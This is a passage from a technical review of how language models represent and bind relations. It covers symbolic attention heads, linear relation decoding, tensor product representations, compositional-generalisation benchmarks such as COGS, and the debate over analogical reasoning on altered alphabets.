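In the lexical mechanism, the model finds "ale" through the name "Ann" rather than through an abstract index that both share. This limits how far Feng and Steinhardt's account extends, but it doesn't contradict their transplants, because their main prompts contained only two pairs, and position is reliable with so few. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the groups, except the very first. They suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

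## The view that relations are carried by operations

Some researchers think a model handles a relation by applying an operation to its vectors, whereas tensor products and binding IDs are accounts of what a vector contains. The operation could be an attention head comparing two tokens, or a series of layers turning the vector for "Miles Davis" into one for "trumpet". The evidence for this view comes from tasks where the model has to find a rule in the prompt and from tasks where it recalls a fact from training.

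### A rule over random tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied patterns of three tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. A typical prompt has two complete lines and an incomplete one:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

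The right continuation is "ks". Because the tokens are random, associations from training don't help, and the model has to use the relation between the tokens in each line. Llama-3.1 70B, the main model in the study, was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in turn:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, convert tokens into variables. At the second "iac", the query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value there represents the token's place in its line, not its identity, so the head writes something like "same as the first", which is the variable A. In the ABB line "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the head would match the second token and write B.
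2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern. At the last "^", they attend to the third token of each complete line and copy the variable they find there, which is A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, convert the variable back into a token. The first token of the last line, "ks", carries the variable A. The heads use the predicted A as a query, find "ks" and copy it to the output.

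### Telling a variable from a token

To find these heads, the researchers needed prompts that differ in the rule and in nothing else that could affect the answer. They built pairs like this one:

| Rule | First line | Second line | Third line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same answer, and the third token of each complete line is also the same. The researchers copied a head's output at those third tokens from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output represented only the token, nothing should change. If it represented the variable, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "ixe". They measured the effect as

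score = [z\*(ixe) − z\*(ks)] − [z(ixe) − z(ks)]

where z is the model's raw score for a token before the change and z\* is its score afterwards. A positive result means that the change moved the model toward "ixe".

The same exchange at the last "^" identifies the induction heads. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped the last two tokens, so that the second prompt ended in "ixe ks" and its answer was "ixe". The heads that passed a strict statistical test appeared in the expected order, from early to late layers, and mostly attended to the expected tokens. But the score measures how far a change moved the model toward the predicted answer, not how often the answer changed.

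The researchers then compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. They worked out which outputs should resemble each other if a head represented only the variable, and which should if it represented only the token. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the actual similarities:

| Heads | Variable only | Token only |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
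| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads clearly retain some information about the token. Even so, on prompts whose tokens were not in its training data, a linear probe distinguished A from B with 98.6% accuracy from the abstraction heads' outputs and 98.1% from the induction heads' outputs. Part of each output is therefore the same whatever the tokens are.

Finally, the researchers disabled heads one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. The model evidently needs the high-scoring heads for this task.

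### Other models and other relations

Yang and colleagues repeated the search in twelve more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did worse and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the same three stages in three model families and found that they were active even before the models had enough examples to be accurate. Copying activations from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no example, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Copying activations from the induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common, as expected if those activations contained the rule rather than its instances.

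Repetition is one of the simplest relations, so Yang and colleagues also tested analogies. In one task, the model had to replace the last letter of a group with its successor, turning [i j k] into [i j l], or replace the first letter with its predecessor. In another, it had to complete pairs of synonyms, such as "lazy : idle", or antonyms, such as "energetic : idle". Llama-3.1 70B got between 77% and 99% of these right, and the three stages appeared again.

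However, the stages did not always consist of the same heads. For the two repetition rules, the induction heads' scores had a correlation of 0.54, so heads that mattered for one rule tended to matter for the other. For synonyms and antonyms, the correlation was −0.63. Between the verbal analogies and the repetition task, it was only 0.08 for abstraction heads and −0.10 for retrieval heads. The model seems to process different relations in similar stages but with partly different heads.

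Unlike repetition, the letter task also requires the model to produce a letter that is not in the incomplete line, such as the "z" needed to continue [w x y] as [w x z]. The researchers found that the small networks that process each token separately had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. This suggests that the model first fetches "y" and then applies "successor" to it.

The relation may still exist as a vector. The symbolic induction heads' scores had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors. A function vector represents a task, such as "give the antonym", and adding it to a model's activations for another prompt makes the model perform that task. In the letter task, the induction heads may therefore supply a vector for "successor", which later layers apply to the letter.

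### Whether the variables are roles

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because at least part of the activation for a variable stays the same whichever token takes the variable's place, and because the variable points to content stored elsewhere. They leave open whether models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them.

By this description, A and B could well be roles, filled by "ks" and "ixe" respectively. But Yang and colleagues assume, following the work on binding IDs, that the model joins a variable to a token by adding the two vectors at the token's position. Addition is enough there because every token has its own activation, so ks + A and ixe + B stay separate. If all four vectors were added into one, the sum wouldn't show which token goes with which variable, as a tensor product would. The experiments on Llama don't test how the model joins the vectors.

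In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) provide some evidence from small transformers they trained only on ABA and ABB patterns. They averaged the activation at the third token of the complete line over 1,000 ABA prompts, did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the activations for new ABA prompts at every layer, and subtracted it for new ABB prompts. In the best conditions, the model always gave the opposite rule's answer.

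This result favors addition. In a tensor product code, changing the variable from A to B for a token f requires adding

W(f ⊗ (B − A))

which depends on f. In an additive code the change is B − A for every token, and one fixed difference did work for all of them. It could also work in a product code if the filler vectors had a large component in common, because the average difference would then supply most of the required change.

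At the end of the prompt, the same models show something closer to a tensor product. The last activation initially held the two tokens of the incomplete line in separate subspaces, one for A and one for B. Over the following layers, a rule-dependent transformation resembling a rotation moved the correct token into the subspace that determines the output. This took the place of symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, which the models lacked. If the subspaces came from orthogonal role vectors, the rotation would be a form of unbinding, with the rule selecting the role to unbind. Li and Webb do not make this comparison, and their analysis of the subspaces did not test whether a token is encoded the same way in both.

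The models developed reusable variables only when their training data were varied enough. The table gives the share of new prompts on which the exchange of A and B flipped the answer:

| Training data | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same variable | All: about 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of different tokens | 100: 5% | 500: nearly 100% |
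| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

With 100 tokens and two rules, the models answered new prompts correctly even though the exchange rarely had any effect. They had evidently solved the task another way, so a model can solve relational problems without variables of this kind. The flip rate rose sharply only after much longer training.

Attention heads were not necessary either. Li and Webb trained a multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention, and the exchange flipped its answers 100% of the time in all five runs. It is unknown how this network implements the variables. The exchange can detect a reusable variable, but can't identify which operations produce or use it.

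### Recalling a fact with one affine map

Nothing in the sentence "Miles Davis plays the" says which instrument he played, so the model has to recall it from training. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what computation leads from the subject, Miles Davis, to the object, trumpet. They took s, the activation at the last token of the subject in one of the model's layers, and o, the final activation from which the model predicts the next word. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. For some relations, though, the result is close to a single affine map, which multiplies s by a matrix and adds an offset:

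o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

The matrix W_r and the offset b_r depend on the relation r and are the same for every subject. To get W_r, the researchers calculated how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples. They did not train W_r to give correct answers. W_r underestimated the size of the changes, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model.

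The study tested 47 relations, from the instruments people play to the past tenses of verbs, using only facts the model knew. In 48% of the relations, the map matched the model's answer for more than half of the subjects. Agreement averaged 0.59 across all relations.

Simpler maps were less accurate, including one that only added a fixed vector to s, as in the analogy of "king" and "queen". The matrix therefore matters, but the relative importance of the matrix and the vector varies by relation. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia (2025) found that the matrix alone does nearly as well as the full affine map for relations between forms of a word.

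A map that predicts the answer might still have little to do with how the model finds it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used the map in reverse to calculate a change to the subject:

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o is the final activation for Miles Davis and o′ is the one for Cat Stevens, who played the guitar. Adding Δs to the activation at "Davis" should make the model answer "guitar". Edits like this succeeded 81% of the time on average, and at different layers they worked about as well as inserting the whole activation for the other person.

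The figure is higher than the 0.59 for prediction, perhaps because an edit only has to push the activation far enough in the right direction. The researchers also chose the layer for each relation, and the number of dimensions kept when inverting W_r, to make the edits as successful as possible. Both tests checked only the first token of the answer. The edits are still good evidence that the map captures something the model uses, since the map's predictions came from the model's own response to small changes.

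The maps can also extract facts that the model doesn't state. When a prompt contained two statements that the capital of England is Oslo and then the start of a third, GPT-J almost always repeated the error. It gave the true answer on 2% of 11,891 prompts of this kind, while the map for the relation, applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54%. So the map can extract a fact from the activation even when something else determines the output.

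### Where one map is not enough

The method failed almost completely for some relations. No linear map that the researchers tried agreed with GPT-J on more than 6% of company CEOs, although the model named dozens of them correctly. The method tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure over several layers.

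McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, looked for a pattern in these failures. (This is Michael McCoy, not the McCoy of the work on tensor products.) They found that a relation's map generalizes better from one subject to another the closer the subjects are in meaning. It also generalizes better for facts that the model retrieves accurately than for uncertain or wrong ones.

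The first factor might only mean that uncertain facts are noisy. The second is a problem for the idea of one map per relation, since a fixed matrix should work equally well for a trumpeter and a physicist. If its success depends on how similar the subjects are, the operation itself must vary with the subject. The relation would then be closer to

o = F_r(s)

where F_r is a curved function that a matrix approximates well only within a neighborhood of similar subjects. Michael McCoy and his colleagues compare this with the way people understand adjectives, whose contribution depends on the noun. Red hair and red wine, for instance, are different colors. A non-linear account can therefore explain why a map estimated from a few examples works for some subjects and fails for others, but it also gives up the simple formula that made the original finding attractive.

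The same results limit what tensor products can explain. If the relation vector stays fixed, the product of a relation and a subject is linear in the subject, so it can't produce the curvature either. DISCOVER avoids this limit because, unlike the affine maps, it doesn't have to start from the model's vector for a word unchanged. It learns its own vector for every filler, which need not be a linear function of the model's vector.

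### One matrix per relation or one tensor for all

A map per relation treats "plays the instrument" as a matrix that acts on a subject. In the third-order tensors of Halford and colleagues, a relation is a vector, which the code multiplies with the vectors for the two related items. The forms meet when one contracts the tensor with the relation vector, which means multiplying them along one of the tensor's indices and adding up the results. This leaves a matrix:

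W_r = Σ rₖTₖ

Here Tₖ is the kth slice of the tensor and rₖ is the kth number in the relation vector.

As before, let Ann be (2, 1) and Bob (1, 3), and let the relations be taller = (1, 0) and older = (0, 1). To store that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is older than Ann, the tensor needs two slices:

| Slice | Contents | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann ⊗ Bob | (2, 6), (1, 3) |
| Second | Bob ⊗ Ann | (2, 1), (6, 3) |

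Contracting the tensor with "taller" leaves the first slice, which is the matrix for that relation. Applying Ann's unbinding vector to this matrix recovers Bob, as before, and would give the same answer without the rest of the tensor.

The difference appears when the relation is unknown. To find how Ann is related to Bob, one applies Ann's unbinding vector, (0.6, −0.2), to the first position in each slice and Bob's, (−0.2, 0.4), to the second. The first slice gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for "taller". With separate matrices, one would have to try each relation in turn. Relation vectors can also resemble one another, and a network could learn a vector for a new relation without learning a whole matrix.

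The matrices in this example contain the facts themselves. Those that Hernandez and colleagues built can't, because eight examples are enough to build a map that works for other subjects. The facts must come from the subject's activation, which earlier layers have filled with information. Consistent with this, the maps did much worse on the initial word vectors. Such a map could be an unbinding operation. If the activation for Miles Davis were a linearly transformed TPR containing trumpet ⊗ instrument, Alton ⊗ birthplace and so on, a single affine map could undo the transformation and unbind "instrument", as in the probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed. The matrix for each relation would then be a fixed tensor contracted with that role's unbinding vector. But an affine map could also read the instrument from an activation that stored each attribute in its own unrelated subspace.

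Any set of relation matrices can be written in the tensor form. The matrices become the tensor's slices, and each relation gets a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which selects its slice. The tensor form adds something new only if relations share slices, so that there are fewer slices than relations or a new relation can use the existing slices.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same 47 relations in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. In GPT-J, separate matrices for the relations contain about 788 million numbers. The researchers replaced these matrices with a small third-order tensor and three matrices that connect it to the model's vectors for relations, subjects and objects. In one of the sizes they tried, the tensor had eight 100-by-100 slices, so the 47 relations had to share slices, and the whole system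 had about 932,000 numbers.

Systems with under a million numbers answered correctly more often than the separate matrices, including compressed matrices trained in the same way. The relations therefore have a lot in common. The advantage was modest on new subjects. On a larger set of 79 relations, the systems were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

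The researchers then applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that many maps were interchangeable. For example, the map for the gender associated with an occupation did better on personal characteristics than the map made for those characteristics. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, more than they represent particular relations. A map that only extracts "country" would not distinguish the country where someone was born from the country where they live.

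In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) write an entire transformer as a fourth-order tensor that describes how each number in the input vectors contributes to each number in the output. They report that this tensor approximates the affine relations better than matrix-based alternatives. The tensor changes with every input, so it describes what the network does with that input and is not a store of relations.

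The hardest test of a shared tensor is whether it works for a relation it was not trained on. Christ and colleagues gave the tensor the language model's vector for a new relation and checked whether the resulting matrix worked. With ordinary relations, it did so only when the new relation was so close to a familiar one that their matrices were interchangeable. With arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6" or "minus 3", the new matrices gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. When the researchers replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the system could still memorize its training examples but did far worse on new ones, so its success on new examples depended on similarities among the relation vectors. However, the researchers trained the tensor themselves, so the result doesn't show that the language model multiplies the same vectors when it does arithmetic.

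## The view that models have no general mechanism for relations

A model that has tensor products, shared indices or heads that write variables can use them on any item. Sceptics doubt that language models have any mechanism this general. They think a model relies on many narrow procedures that work on material resembling its training text. A network that could bind any filler to any role should handle a word it knows as a subject just as well when the word appears as an object. Sceptics cite behavioral evidence that neural networks have often failed to do this.

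### Familiar words in new positions

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, turned this argument into one of the field's most widely used tests. A network reads an English sentence and writes out its meaning as a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula, slightly simplified, is

hedgehog(x₁) and cake(x₄) and eat.agent(x₂, x₁) and eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each subscript is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. So x₂ is the eating, x₁ is the eater and x₄ is what gets eaten.

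The 24,155 training examples had deliberate gaps. "Hedgehog", for instance, appeared in only one training sentence, as the subject, but the test used it as an object in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There were 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Some gaps involved words, like "hedgehog", and others involved structures. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" were always objects in training but were subjects in the test.

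Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two kinds of recurrent network from scratch and accepted only formulas that were exactly right. On new sentences without gaps, the networks averaged 96–99%. On the gaps, they averaged 16–35%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 100 training examples for each word of interest, still all in the old position. These are some of the transformer's results:

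| Seen in training | Tested as | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun as subject | Object | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Common noun as object | Subject | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Common noun on its own | Subject | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Verb in the active | Passive | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "The cake on the plate" as object | Subject | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Up to two nested clauses | Three or more | 0.00 | 0.00 |

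The extra examples were not relevant to the last two rows, where the gap is structural. A transformer with nearly five times as many parameters did no better on the test overall.

The scores of zero are the sceptics' best evidence here. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the gaps that concern words only require a network to fill fixed templates, so succeeding on them demands little. But some failures had causes other than binding. With deep nesting, 90% of the errors came from ending the formula too early. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces large differences in score to three incidental details of how the formulas are written. One kind of recurrent network got 2,591 passives wrong, but only seven of those formulas had the wrong shape. The rest had an error such as "inflate" for "bless" in an otherwise well-formed answer.

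These networks had about ten million parameters and were trained only on the COGS examples. A large language model would be hard to test in the same way, because its training data includes most nouns in most positions.

### Analogies in a strange alphabet

To test a large model on unfamiliar problems, researchers usually change familiar ones. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including some that used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m.

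Lewis and Mitchell (2024) argued in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a solver who understands the relation should still succeed when the alphabet changes. They wrote out a new alphabet in each prompt, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, or with symbols in place of letters. In an alphabet that begins a u c d e, the first string might change from a u c d to a u c e. On the simplest problems, across all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

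The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking for the next or previous letter. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 correctly named the next letter 100% of the time and the previous letter 97% of the time. It could therefore state the relation but still fail to transfer it from one string to another, as one would expect from a narrow procedure.

A second test used grids of digits with one cell left blank. In the original problems, the blank was always at the bottom right.

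| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.715 | 0.810 |
| Blank moved to a random cell | 0.771 | 0.477 |
| Symbols in place of digits | 0.704 | 0.792 |

When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is also the natural continuation of the text, and GPT-4 may have relied on that. The symbols did not hurt its performance, which suggests that it was using the pattern rather than familiar numbers.

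In a third test, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given one. It was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets also test counting, because solving the problems requires converting letters into their positions in the new alphabet, and language models count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it usually wrote code that looked up each letter's position, without being told to, and was then about as accurate as people.

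Lewis and Mitchell rejected the argument. They wrote that people need to know only what "next" means in the alphabet provided, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They also noted that code helped much less with two of the six tasks, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter and sorting a scrambled sequence.

The error counts that Webb and colleagues published support this. GPT-4 with code got all 20 repair problems and 14 of the 20 sorting problems wrong. However, 16 of the 20 wrong repairs followed a valid rule that the researchers had not intended, as did 46% of its errors overall, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which is the correct order in the new alphabet, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the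 example, and gives h a q r j. A solver who swaps them has picked the less abstract rule, but that rule still requires binding letters to positions.

The dispute is over for the best models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb's problems to five newer models. The relevant letters were either neighbors in the scrambled alphabet or two places apart.

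| Model | Neighbors | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in Webb's study scored 51.5% on the harder version, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, makes almost no mistakes. Some of the others still have the old weakness. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 3% of the faulty sequences and GLM-5.3 repaired 7%. But results on altered alphabets aren't evidence that language models in general lack this ability.

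### Combining two relations

Analogies of this kind involve one relation at a time. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, built problems that combine two. A simple one is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". The model has to find what Mary has and then recall what kind of thing it is. In one of the hardest, Frida Kahlo has a biro and Meryl Streep has a telephone, and the model has to complete a sentence about the use of the object that "the artist" doesn't have. It has to work out that the artist is Kahlo, pick the object that isn't hers, and recall that people use telephones to communicate.

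GPT-4, the best of the ten models tested, averaged 71.5%. On the hardest problems with a negation, every model scored below 40%. The models did much better on simpler problems that tested the steps separately. Among the Llama models and their relatives, the gap between scores on the separate steps and on the full problems widened with model size. Changing the word order had a far smaller effect. The models therefore had trouble combining relations rather than reading the sentences. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

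The researchers then looked inside Vicuna-33B, an open model derived from Llama, while it answered yes-or-no versions of the problems. One example states that Sarah is slow, Donna is rational and Steven is selfless, and asks whether Steven is altruistic. The process, somewhat simplified, is this:

1. At "altruistic", earlier heads bring in the fact with the matching adjective, that Steven is selfless.
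2. At "Steven" in the question, other heads bring in the fact about Steven, which is the same one.
3. Two heads, which Ni and colleagues call True heads, attend from "altruistic" to "Steven" if the two facts match. Two others, the False heads, do so if they don't.

These heads respond to whether the facts match, whatever the facts are about. Outside the benchmark, a small classifier using only the activity of these four heads was 87% accurate at judging whether one everyday sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model in the same family, scored 91% on that task.

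To test whether the heads affect the output, Ni and colleagues made the True heads attend as expected and switched off the False heads when the right answer was yes, and did the reverse when it was no. Accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. The gain shows that the heads influence the output, but not that the models could have reached these scores unaided, because the researchers used the right answer to decide which heads to switch on.

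Another of their experiments helps explain the failures. Several other heads in Vicuna-33B attended to the right words less on hard problems than on easy ones. Accuracy rose when the researchers replaced such a head's attention with that of the other head in the model that came closest to the right pattern. Often, then, some head had attended to the right word but couldn't pass it on to the next step. This suggests that a model can have reusable parts and still connect them unreliably. It doesn't fit the idea that models have no general mechanism, since the True and False heads work on many topics.

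### What behavior leaves open

Accuracy alone can't identify the process a model used, as Long and colleagues note. When GPT-4 used code, a Python list stored each letter's position, so the model had less to track in its activations. A model that writes out its reasoning can likewise keep relations separate in its text. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores are therefore compatible with its using tensor products, indices or neither. Even without such aids, Li and Webb's small transformers sometimes solved new prompts although they had no reusable variables.

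Failure is just as ambiguous, because a system with a fully general way of binding can still fail if it miscounts, stops writing too soon or has a poor vector for a rare word. People got barely half of Webb's harder problems right, which is hardly evidence that they can't bind letters to positions. Lewis and Mitchell's checks were valuable because they ruled out one such alternative explanation, but no list of checks can rule out all of them.

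### Regular codes without a general rule

McCoy and colleagues find tensor products in networks of the same general kind as those that failed on COGS, so they need another explanation for the failures. In their August 2026 paper, they suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for the combinations it has encountered. It would then represent every familiar pair of word and role in a regular way but be unable to produce the code for a new pair.

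They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word and is known for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. With made-up numbers, if man is (1, 0), woman is (1, 1) and king is (3, 0), the result is (3, 1), which is where training would put "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table. Training places each word separately, and nothing in the method forces related words to have related vectors. If the training text had never mentioned queens, the entry for "queen" would have stayed at some arbitrary value such as (0.2, −0.1), even though the rest of the table would be as regular as before.

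The example proves that a model can have regular codes and still fail to generalize. The table of results above lets us test whether this also explains the failures on COGS. If the transformer had codes only for combinations in its training data, 100 sentences with "hedgehog" as subject should have helped no more than one, because "hedgehog" as object was still missing. But accuracy on such nouns rose from 0.31 to 0.86. The network could evidently put a noun in a new role if it had learned the noun well. After a single sentence, it probably lacked a good vector for the word itself. That problem is close to the case of "queen", where a word is missing, but it isn't a lack of codes for new combinations.

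The explanation fits the structural gaps better. The training set had many phrases like "the cake on the plate" as objects but none as subjects, and the transformer got none of the new cases with such phrases as subjects right. But other explanations also fit that result, such as that the network never treated the phrase as a unit.

A direct test would be to fit a TPR to a network trained without certain pairs, then check whether the network's activations for those pairs match the formula's predictions. The held-out pairs of McCoy and colleagues can't settle this, because the researchers left them out when fitting the formula but not when training the network. They leave to future work whether the idea applies to networks more complex than a lookup table.

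They also concede a good deal with this reply. If a network's codes are regular only where it has been trained, the form of those codes can't explain how it handles a new arrangement, and the sceptics would be right that it has no general mechanism for building them. The lack of such a mechanism may seldom matter in practice for a large language model, because its training text covers so many combinations.

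### Three views of symbols in networks

The disagreement is part of an older one about whether theories of intelligence need symbols at all. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions:

- **Eliminativism:** the success of neural networks allows us to drop symbols from the theory. Symbolic descriptions are sometimes a handy approximation, but they don't describe the process that actually occurs.
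- **Implementationalism:** a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one underneath. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this view.
- **Limitivism:** networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. This is Smolensky's position, from 1988.

The positions predict different error rates when one symbol in a network is replaced with another. The replacement should always have the expected effect if the network implements symbols exactly, and rarely if symbols play no part in the process. In GPT-OSS, such edits have the expected effect 90% of the time on average, which fits neither prediction.

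McCoy and colleagues find more direct support for limitivism in their experiments on periods. They trained a decoder to write out sentences from the period vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. The decoder reproduced complex sentences exactly 71% of the time from these vectors and 96% of the time from fitted TPRs, even though it had been trained only on the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have a symbolic structure with added noise. The decoder learned to depend on that structure, and the fitted TPRs supply it without the noise.

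This interpretation is reasonable, but it has two complications. First, the formula receives every word and its position as input, so its vector can be complete even where GPT-OSS has partly lost a word. Part of the improvement may therefore come from information that the formula adds. Second, the formula represents only the words of the sentence, whereas a real period vector probably also contains other information, such as hints about what comes next. This extra information could interfere with decoding but would be useful to GPT-OSS. The researchers acknowledge that departures from exact symbols may help a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge.

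The comparison also does not favor tensor products in particular. A formula that gave each word-position pair its own unrelated vector would remove noise too, because it would also average over many sentences.

The result supports limitivism's claim about approximation more than its claim about a limit. McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit, but mention more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision and less noise as candidates. Each implies a different prediction. For example, if the limit is one of network size, the gap between 0.71 and 0.96 should shrink in larger models of the same kind.

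### Where symbols still matter

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from different sides of these debates, including Thomas McCoy, from the tensor product work, and Taylor Webb, from the analogy dispute. It argues that neural networks now show the abilities that once served as evidence for symbols in the human mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If a network can do such things, then doing them is no longer proof that people think in symbols.

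Griffiths and his co-authors nevertheless keep a place for symbols, using a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. Marr's computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. His algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. Grammar, logic and arithmetic describe the problems that a language model faces, whatever goes on inside it. For example, "Ann is taller than Bob" implies that Bob is shorter than Ann, however a model reaches that conclusion. The claim that models use tensor products, by contrast, is about the algorithmic level. Griffiths and his colleagues think that settling such claims will require better tests and a closer look at how networks produce their answers.

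Symbols also matter in training, since language, code and mathematics are symbolic systems. The same paper suggests a reason why large models do much better than the networks trained on COGS. In meta-learning, a network is trained on many small learning problems, each of which requires generalizing from a few examples to new ones. Even small standard networks became much better at recombining familiar parts after this training, and learning to predict varied text may have a similar effect. On this account, a general ability to handle relations would come from training, not from the network's design.

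Griffiths and colleagues go further and say that modern networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems. This claim is harder to establish because every large language model learns from such data, so there is no equally large model trained without it for comparison. Networks trained on video from wearable cameras so far lack strong symbolic abilities, but they were trained on far less data.

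## Does showing that a transformer could do it show that it does?

Several papers show how a transformer could manipulate abstract symbols, in response to critics who have long argued that neural networks can't. One rewrites attention as unbinding from a tensor product representation, another compiles a symbolic program into a network's weights, and a third proves that, under certain conditions, training finds abstract relations. All three results are sound, but they don't show what a trained language model does.

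### Attention as unbinding

In attention, a step called the softmax turns the scores between a query and the keys into the weights for the values. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, work out what happens without that step. The head's output is then

Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

On the left, the head scores each key kⱼ against the query q, multiplies each value vⱼ by its key's score, and adds up the results. On the right, it first adds the outer products of values and keys into one grid, then multiplies the grid by the query. Both sides always give the same result. The grid is a TPR with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and multiplying it by the query is unbinding.

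In the running example, the query retrieves Ann with or without the grid. Ann's value is (2, 1) and her key is taller = (1, 0), while Bob's value is (1, 3) and his key is shorter = (1, 1). The grid has the rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), as before, and multiplying it by the query (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which is Ann's value. Without the grid, the query's dot products with the two keys are 1 and 0, so the output is 1 times Ann's value plus 0 times Bob's, which is also (2, 1).

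Linear transformers store the grid itself. They add the outer product of each new token's key and value to it, then discard the key and value, so their memory doesn't grow with the text. Schlag and colleagues point out that Smolensky's capacity limit then applies, so retrieval starts to mix values once the grid holds more key-value pairs than a key has numbers.

Simple addition also makes it hard to correct a fact. If a text first places Ann in Paris and then in Rome, the grid returns the sum of the two cities. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the network look up the old value before it writes the new one. Slightly simplified, the update is

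new grid = old grid + β(v − v̄) ⊗ k

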